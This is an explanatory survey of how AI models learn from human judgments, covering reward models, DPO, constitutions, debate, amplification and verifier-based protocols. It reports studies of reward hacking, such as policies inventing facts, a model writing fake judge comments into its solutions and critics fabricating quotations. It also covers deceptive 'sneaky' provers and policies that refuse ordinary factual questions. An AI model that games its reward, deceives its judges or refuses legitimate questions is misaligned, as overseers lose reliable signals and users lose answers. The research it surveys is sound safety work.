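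*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that prominent systems often discard even this split by reducing several annotators' votes to a single majority label. If three annotators from any of these crowds vote on each pair, A wins the majority about 82 percent of the time, and the fitted gap rises from 1 to about 1.5. The gap keeps growing with more annotators, although nobody's preference has become stronger.

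With three or more responses, the formula also acts as a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if nothing restricts the rewards, fitting Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating the other responses. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while 40 percent rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so it averages 60 percent. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, so it averages 70 percent and gets the highest reward, even though most annotators prefer A.

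That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, which critics say rewards blandness. But the result depends on which responses the model happened to sample, and A would win if C were absent. The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 percent and A wins.

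### Dropping the separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model or using reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is expensive to compute because it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore trains the policy itself to reduce

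−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

In practice, this makes winning responses more likely relative to losing ones, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

DPO also treats each comparison as a Bradley-Terry choice, so it can't tell the three crowds apart either. The human model is now inside the policy, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Anyone who has both the trained policy and the starting policy can recover the human model by computing β log(π/π_ref) for a response.

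### AI graders and written constitutions

Developers can also replace the annotators with a language model. The model reads two responses and a set of written principles, then picks the response that better fits the principles. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI and has used it to train its Claude models since 2023.

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), one reason was that Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to new situations. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, alongside some hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*,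 counts more than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the new text.

*Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company uses the constitution in training. Claude generates training data from it, including example conversations, responses in line with the constitution's values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use this data to train later versions of Claude. The company calls the constitution "a crucial part of our model training process" and acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

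Using a constitution moves the model of humans into the constitution's text and the grader. To apply a principle against harmful answers, the grader must judge which answers are harmful, using what it has learned about people from human writing and any earlier feedback. A constitution that relies on reasons and judgment probably depends more on this knowledge than one made of rigid rules.

A constitution doesn't remove disagreement between people either. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution combines many people's principles, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between them. For the crowd that splits 73 to 27, the writers may settle the disagreement in the wording, or the grader may settle it when applying the text. But outsiders can read and dispute the principles in a published constitution, which is much harder with a reward model fitted to anonymous choices.

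### What happens under heavy optimisation

A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained to score highly on it tends to produce responses that it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

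They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

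The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy. The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

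Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy equaled the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise were normally distributed with the same variance, the gold reward would rise half as fast as the proxy but would never fall. So there must also be another kind of error, for example on responses unlike any in the proxy's training data.

Later experiments found the same problem in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-n test up to n = 405. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest scores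 of the three, but those responses had the lowest gold scores.

Adding more comparisons yields only small gains in reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, this formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

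Their theory explains this by noting that M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and that the best of N draws from a normal distribution improves only as √(2 log N). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 percent. They recommend letting the policy drift further as data grows, but only in proportion to log M.

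The newest of these experiments also shows what policies learn to do. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies built on Llama or Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, against proxy reward models from the same two families.

The two proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons, and the researchers matched their accuracy at 79.8 percent. Between 41 and 66 percent of the final gain in proxy score had no corresponding gain in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

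The two proxies were equally accurate but led to very different behaviour. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy, which scored confident details above honest uncertainty, made up facts in 97 to 100 percent of cases. The starting policies already did this in 83 to 95 percent of cases, so training increased it slightly.

Policies trained against the Llama proxy made up facts much less often, in 17 to 30 percent of cases. But they also left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The Llama policy trained this way answered 2 percent of these questions correctly, down from 35 percent before training. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons is therefore a poor predictor of what a policy will learn from it.

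Wang and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour responses from models in their own family, which matters when a developer uses one of its models to grade others. Proxies scored these responses about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but optimisation didn't widen this advantage.

In all these experiments a gold model takes the place of people, so they measure how far a policy can exploit the difference between two models, but not the annotators' own mistakes. If people approve of a wrong answer, a gold model trained on their judgments will probably score it highly too.

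### Training without annotators

The formula for the best policy works for any reward r, so the optimisation step can use a reward that a program computes instead of one that comes from people. Wang and colleagues examined three series of public models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose last training stage uses program-computed rewards. Formatting such as lists and headings became more common when the models trained on preferences, then stayed flat in the last stage.

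If developers remove the annotators and put nothing in their place, every response gets the same reward. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for all responses and cancels with Z(x). The optimiser still works, but the best policy it can find is π_ref, unchanged.

The starting policy still contains a human model because it learned from human text and, in InstructGPT's case, from the contractors' written answers. An AI grader can replace annotators because it draws on the same kind of knowledge about people, so using one doesn't free a system of human models. A program that checks answers can supply a reward without such knowledge, but someone has to define success in advance. Developers turned to human comparisons because they often couldn't do that.

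## Human judges in debate and amplification

People can't always tell which of two answers is better. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who can't tell from reading a program whether it will work. This is the problem of scalable oversight, or how to reward good behaviour that people can't efficiently judge. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate are all meant to replace a hard judgment with easier ones that a person can make reliably. A person still makes those judgments, so the model still learns about that person, but what it has to learn depends on the method.

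### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a simple version of iterated amplification. A person answering a question can ask a model, M, smaller questions. Amp(M) denotes the person and the model working together. Training then adjusts M until it can give the same answers as Amp(M) on its own. With the improved model, the person can answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

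With unlimited data, computing power and model size, M would answer as a person would if they could consult copies of themselves, each of whom could consult further copies. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The hope is that a system made entirely of people is safe if its designers choose those people and their instructions well. But someone in this tree of people may follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. The tree also can't solve a problem that people can't break into parts, for example one that needs a flash of insight.

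In this version, M has to learn what a particular person would conclude after getting help. Its training data may contain only questions and final answers, but those answers depend on which smaller questions the person asked, which replies they trusted and when they stopped. Hubinger notes that if M chooses answers for their consequences, it might simplify them to make the person consulting it easier to predict, which would make M's task easier and its answers less useful.

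Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the reward model from RLHF but gives the raters AI helpers. Suppose a company wants a model that writes long technical reports. It could first train one helper to check citations and another to check arithmetic, since people can judge both kinds of work. Raters would use both helpers when scoring reports, and a reward model would be trained to predict the scores. The reward model would therefore have to learn how an assisted person rates a report, including which of the helpers' warnings that person takes seriously.

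Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that neither this method nor debate has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Ten helpers that learned from the same ratings may all make the same mistake, and a rater who treats their answers as independent will be far too confident.

### Debate, and one question through both methods

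In debate, two models take turns making short statements to a judge, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A debater has to learn what the judge will believe after hearing the other side. Telling the truth is a good way to win if the premise holds, but otherwise the debater gains more by learning the judge's weaknesses.

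Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to amplification. An example adapted from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows where the two methods differ. Suppose a company must decide whether a large change to its software works as intended.

Under amplification, a human reviewer asks the model which functions a code change affects. For each function, the reviewer then asks whether it returns the right values and which outside libraries it uses. In one reply, the model mentions a library function, so the reviewer asks which version of the library the company runs. The company runs an old version that behaves differently, so the reviewer concludes that the change will fail. Developers train the model to give this conclusion directly, and the reviewer can then use the model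 to help review larger changes.

Under debate, one model defends the change and the other attacks it. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The defender works through the function step by step, and the attacker disputes the step that calls the library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the company runs a different version. The reviewer only has to look up the version number.

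In amplification, the reviewer chooses the smaller questions and combines the answers, so a reviewer who never thinks to ask about library versions will miss the fault. In debate, the attacker has a reason to raise it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) suggests, through mathematical analysis, that even complex tasks may need very few human judgments. But the outcome depends heavily on those few judgments, and the debaters choose which ones the human makes.

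### Feedback on results and on reasoning

In their 2021 conversation, Garrabrant and Shah agreed that process feedback usually carries more information about people than outcome feedback. Shah guessed that it would multiply the amount of human information by ten for physics, a number he said he had made up, and increase it by about 1 percent for sales or marketing, because those tasks already involve so much information about people.

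Garrabrant considered a way around this. People might have access to some core of good decision-making that isn't specific to humans but that they can't write down as code. Amplification could then pass on this core and little else about them. He wasn't sure that such a core exists, and he thought amplification would require more than this core anyway, because people also have to oversee the model.

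Debate and amplification can run on outcome feedback alone if people record only results or a program scores them. Shah thought this mostly defeats the purpose. He compared debate run this way to AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned board games by playing against itself, and Garrabrant wouldn't have called it debate at all.

A later Google DeepMind experiment, with Shah as a co-author, allows a partial test of this claim. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems with three different sources of reward: a program that compared the final answer with the correct one, a weaker language model that judged the solution, and the same judge after it had also read a critique. The model being trained wrote both the solutions and the critiques. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final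 answer was right, not whether its reasoning was sound. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

The program gave the best result without any feedback on reasoning. This partly supports Garrabrant and Shah, because debate has little purpose when a program can check the answer. Kenton and colleagues agree that anyone who had the correct answers would simply use them. But many tasks have no such program. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points to tasks with subjective or fuzzy descriptions, where a person has to verify the output.

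For tasks like these, Garrabrant and Shah's claim looks too strong. The judge in the experiment judged only the final answer, yet an argument about the reasoning made the verdict more reliable. So debate can be useful even if nobody grades the reasoning, as long as the judge can use criticism of it as evidence.

The experiment also shows that outcome feedback can teach a model a lot about its judge. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments in its solutions written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

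Mathematics has almost nothing to do with people, so on Shah's original view the model should have learned little about the judge. It learned a lot because the judge decided which results counted as correct. Outcome feedback is nearly independent of humans only when neither a person nor a model trained on human writing determines the outcome.

Debate kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, but only when critiques had a length limit. In early runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques, which the judge favoured. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

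### Predicting the judge instead of answering

People can easily notice when a model poses as its judge in writing, but less easily when it has learned to predict what the judge would say. Suppose radiologists train a model to answer questions about scans, and it learns to detect tumours that they would miss. The model could report what it detects or predict what a radiologist would write. These policies give the same answers when the radiologist is right, but when the radiologist misses a tumour, training rewards the prediction and penalises the true report. Amplification and debate reduce the number of such mistakes, but the incentive to predict the judge remains wherever people still make them.

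In 2021, Christiano considered hiding enough information from a model, about people or about its own training, that it couldn't predict people's answers and might learn to answer honestly instead. A model with no information about people would have no human model to reuse. This is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's case for avoiding human models, but Christiano decided against the approach.

Christiano thought that some information would always leak, because the things people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Training might then produce a policy somewhere between honest answers and predictions. A model could also learn to translate its own understanding of the world into a human one and answer from that. Hiding information can't prevent this, since the answers people give during training already show how they understand the world. More generally, he worried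 about any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts secret from an increasingly capable system.

It would also be hard to check that the model had not learned the facts about people that developers kept secret from it. Developers could train a second model to extract those facts from the first model's internal states, and train the first so that the second fails. But this only works if the second model hasn't already learned the facts elsewhere. Developers could ensure that for a random number by drawing a new one for each test, but they can't draw new facts about what people are like.

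Christiano accepted that hiding information defeats his specific arguments that the problem is hard, and he said he might return to it if other approaches failed. He preferred methods that still work when a model understands people and its own training well. His objections apply most directly to models that learn from human answers. If a program supplies the reward, there are no human answers to predict, although a model could still exploit errors in the program.

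### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews experiments up to 2024, which gave mixed results. Short debates about a story didn't make judges more accurate. Later debates did when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. Some of the gains may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work on simple oversight methods and found a similar problem. The good results probably came partly from the human evaluators knowing things that the models didn't, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

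The October 2026 study that reviewed those experiments also included a new one, with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects debated. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic air travel. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

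Participants had to choose between two statements, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison condition called consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer while the participant asked questions, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Debate corrected some mistaken people, but a single judge was still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, which would make the training signal very noisy.

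The debaters in that study were not trying to exploit the judges' biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they do. In debates about detective stories with known solutions, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both used the same facts and could not invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four devices: repeating an early framing, adding length, using flawed logic or adding professional-sounding jargon. They rewrote the true side in some debates and the false side in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

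The devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the rewritten side and none away from it, so the result doesn't measure the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But training would also select for arguments that persuade judges, and over many more attempts.

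### When a model replaces the person

Debate training needs far more verdicts than people can easily give, so developers would like to use models as judges, but model judges don't respond to debate as people do. In the study with 507 participants, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's went from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

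When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts as a panel, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's verdict. Minority judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges with the wrong answer corrected it. Mixing different models reversed this pattern, but the result was statistically clear only in panels of seven.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a model judge. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the improvement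 came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters in training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. One good critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also didn't train the debaters, so their results can't show whether rebuttals would help during training, as a reply did with the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' work.

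### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several problems with the rules but couldn't fix one. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and thought they might limit amplification too, since both methods break large questions into small ones.

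Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. One of these claims is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97, and the opponent can easily find the factor. But if the number is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. Both debaters know from the fast test that one of the claims is false, but neither can say which, so the opponent can't show the judge the error.

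An alternative is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when there is a short version that an AI system can check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits that claim further. This continues until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting where Bob's earlier probabilities disagree with his later ones. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces Bob's later probabilities.

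Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime and divides this into ten claims, each saying that a different range contains no factor. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten is false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's probability for it will be off by only 0.1. If she again hides the flaw among ten smaller claims, the error is at most 0.01. She gains very little because her reward is proportional to Bob's error.

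Some correct arguments also fail. Bob could give the same ten probabilities if the number really were prime, and an honest Alice would have trouble showing that he was wrong. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. The argument about ranges has ρ = 10, because any one of ten errors would overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ = 4.

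They prove that an honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its parts has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument splits. For a dishonest Alice, they prove that some Bob can keep her average reward to at most that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This holds even when her arguments are unstable, so instability makes the system less useful but not less safe. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

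The guarantee may be hard to use. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256 of a unit of reward, and training would have to detect differences of that size. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. With ten claims this factor is about a billion, so each split has to contain only a few claims.

These results also assume that the person in the last round judges correctly. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a version of debate in which Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in some fraction ε of the human judgments. The proposal assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and somebody still has to choose ε. A reader of the proposal objected that experiments can't settle the choice, because many questions that need a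 human judge have no independent source of correct answers.

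## Replacing the human judge with a program that checks answers

Debate and amplification both depend on a human judge, and a model can learn the judge's weaknesses along with the task. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that some of the technical results might carry over if a "purely algorithmic, independent system" replaced the human judge. The obvious candidate is a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects an answer by a fixed computation. A verifier is useful only if checking an answer is much easier than finding one, which is true of many mathematical problems.

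### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

Matrix multiplication combines two square grids of numbers, A and B, into a third. If each grid has n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. Suppose an untrusted system reports that the product is C. Freivalds' algorithm checks this without computing the product. It draws a column r of n random 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. This means multiplying a grid by a column three times, at n² multiplications each, so one check takes about 3 million when n is 1,000.

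If C is correct, A(Br) and Cr always agree. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the check catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43), so the check misses it. The wrong number is in the second column, so the check catches it whenever the second entry of r is 1, which happens half the time.

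A wrong answer passes a single check with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. Once the other entries of r are fixed, the entry of (AB − C)r in the same row as d is a fixed number plus d times r_j. This can't be zero both when r_j is 0 and when r_j is 1, so at least one of the two values exposes the error. Twenty independent rounds miss an error with probability at most 1/2^20, which is less than one in a million, and take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

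The guarantee applies equally to honest mistakes and deliberate deception, as long as the system can't predict r. A system that knew r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column and still pass the check.

### What a weak judge can decide

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a powerful but untrusted prover, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the two standard conditions. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does. Repeating the exchange can make both error rates tiny.

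Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, use a classic example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The prover claims that no renaming of the points would make two graphs identical. Nobody knows a short written proof of this that a program could always check quickly. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the graphs, shuffle its labels and ask the prover which one it started from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover always gets this right. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is again less than one in a million.

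Complexity theorists group problems by the resources they need. A program can quickly solve problems in the class P and quickly check solutions to problems in NP. PSPACE, which is thought to be much larger, contains the problems a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, though doing so may take an extremely long time. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who sees only an answer and some evidence can decide problems in NP, while a judge who watches two perfect debaters can decide any problem in PSPACE.

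Counting primes shows how a program can act as the judge. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 169. She must also say how many are below 500. If she correctly says 95, her claim implies that there are 74 between 500 and 1,000. There are really 73, so Bob challenges that half. Alice then splits that half, and after about ten rounds she is defending a false claim about a single number. Doubling the range would add one round. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and test whether the final number is prime.

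Irving and colleagues had already replaced the human judge in this theorem with an arbitrary fast program to make the mathematics possible, so Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion doesn't weaken the result. But it does remove much of the reason for having two debaters, because the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can also convince a fast verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem.

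A second debater helps when part of the task has no exact definition. Complexity theorists model such a part as an oracle, which answers questions without showing how. The oracle could stand for a person's judgment or a web search. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem fails once a computation can consult an oracle. The theorem about debate still holds in that case. This supports Shah's view that debate loses most of its purpose without a person, at least for what is possible in principle.

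### Where a person remains in doubly-efficient debate

Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one of them, one debater writes out every step of a long computation, the other points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of each debater, which can't coordinate their answers.

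For a computation of T steps, the judge's work grows only with the logarithm of T, and the number of questions for a person stays constant. A program can settle the disputed step if it is arithmetic, but a person has to decide if it is a matter of judgment.

People's answers vary, so in another version of the protocol Alice states a probability. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

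The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it grows with K², where K measures how far small changes in the individual judgments can move the final result. Even at K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a machine-checked version of the proof, which uses different constants. Both versions show how the number of ratings grows, but neither gives a realistic estimate of how many a debate would need.

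The debaters also need models of humans. Alice has to estimate what raters will say, and the theorems assume that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. So although doubly-efficient debate needs fewer human answers for long tasks, it requires better human models.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) identifies cases in which one prover is enough even when the task depends on human judgment. The result must be robust, meaning that it stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. Suppose a verdict on a contract depends on 10,000 judgments and would stay the same if 1 percent of them were wrong. If more than 1 percent are false, a random sample of 500 has a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one false answer. The full protocols also have to stop the prover from lying about which questions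 the computation used.

This can't work for tasks where the verdict depends on every one of the 10,000 judgments, because the verifier would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest building in redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That protects against scattered mistakes, but not against a mistake that most people make.

### Training models to convince a checker

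Researchers design these protocols by hand for problems they understand well. In a prover-verifier game, models instead learn to give answers that a weaker system can check. The weaker system is usually also a trained network, so "checker" describes it better than "verifier", which can suggest a fixed program.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small language model, the checker, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a much larger model to play two provers. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that did. The only fixed judge was a program that compared final answers with the known ones.

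Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although nobody had used their judgments in training. A checker with about a thousandth of the prover's training computation worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

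Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put Kirchner and colleagues' prover at about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to get the right answer. To avoid this loss, they trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so that a checker could follow them. On new problems, the solver scored 57.0 percent and the rewritten solutions 56.9 percent, while an ordinary prover-verifier game with the same model reached 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also acknowledge that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

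Hammond and Adam-Day applied several such games to software. A checker had to decide whether a Python program met a written description, with help from stronger models whose objectives only partly matched its own. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best results came from letting the checker question one or two of the stronger models over several rounds, which raised its accuracy by around 11 percent over that of a checker trained alone.

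In both experiments, the checker learned from examples with known answers, and nothing guarantees that it will resist arguments unlike those it has seen. Hammond and Adam-Day caution against treating their method as a guarantee of safety. They also point out that these games train powerful models partly to mislead weaker ones, a skill that might work on people too.

Self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2024, return to a fixed verifier. The model is trained to give an answer and then prove it to a verifier written by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this verifier helps train the model and also checks each answer when the model is in use. The protection against false answers therefore doesn't depend on how well training went. A badly trained model will fail to prove many correct answers, but it won't get more false ones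 accepted than the verifier's design allows. However, as Chen and colleagues observe, the method applies only to problems that already have an interactive proof.

Current models often fail to satisfy such verifiers. Shu and colleagues tested ten of them on 100 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 over three runs. It passed 25 of the 36 tasks that needed a single piece of evidence, 21 of the 40 that needed a conversation, and 16 of the 24 that used existing proof tools. In eight of the conversation tasks it found the right method and still failed, sometimes because it broke the rules of the exchange. The designers kept the chance of accepting a false claim below one in 8 million, so an acceptance was very strong evidence that a claim was true, while a rejection was much weaker evidence that the model had been wrong.

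People can contribute a great deal to a system's success even when a program does all the judging. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, passed 9 of the 40 conversation tasks on its own and 22 when an expert explained in the prompt how the problem was built and suggested a strategy. General advice about the type of problem left its score at 9.

### When the rules are the judge

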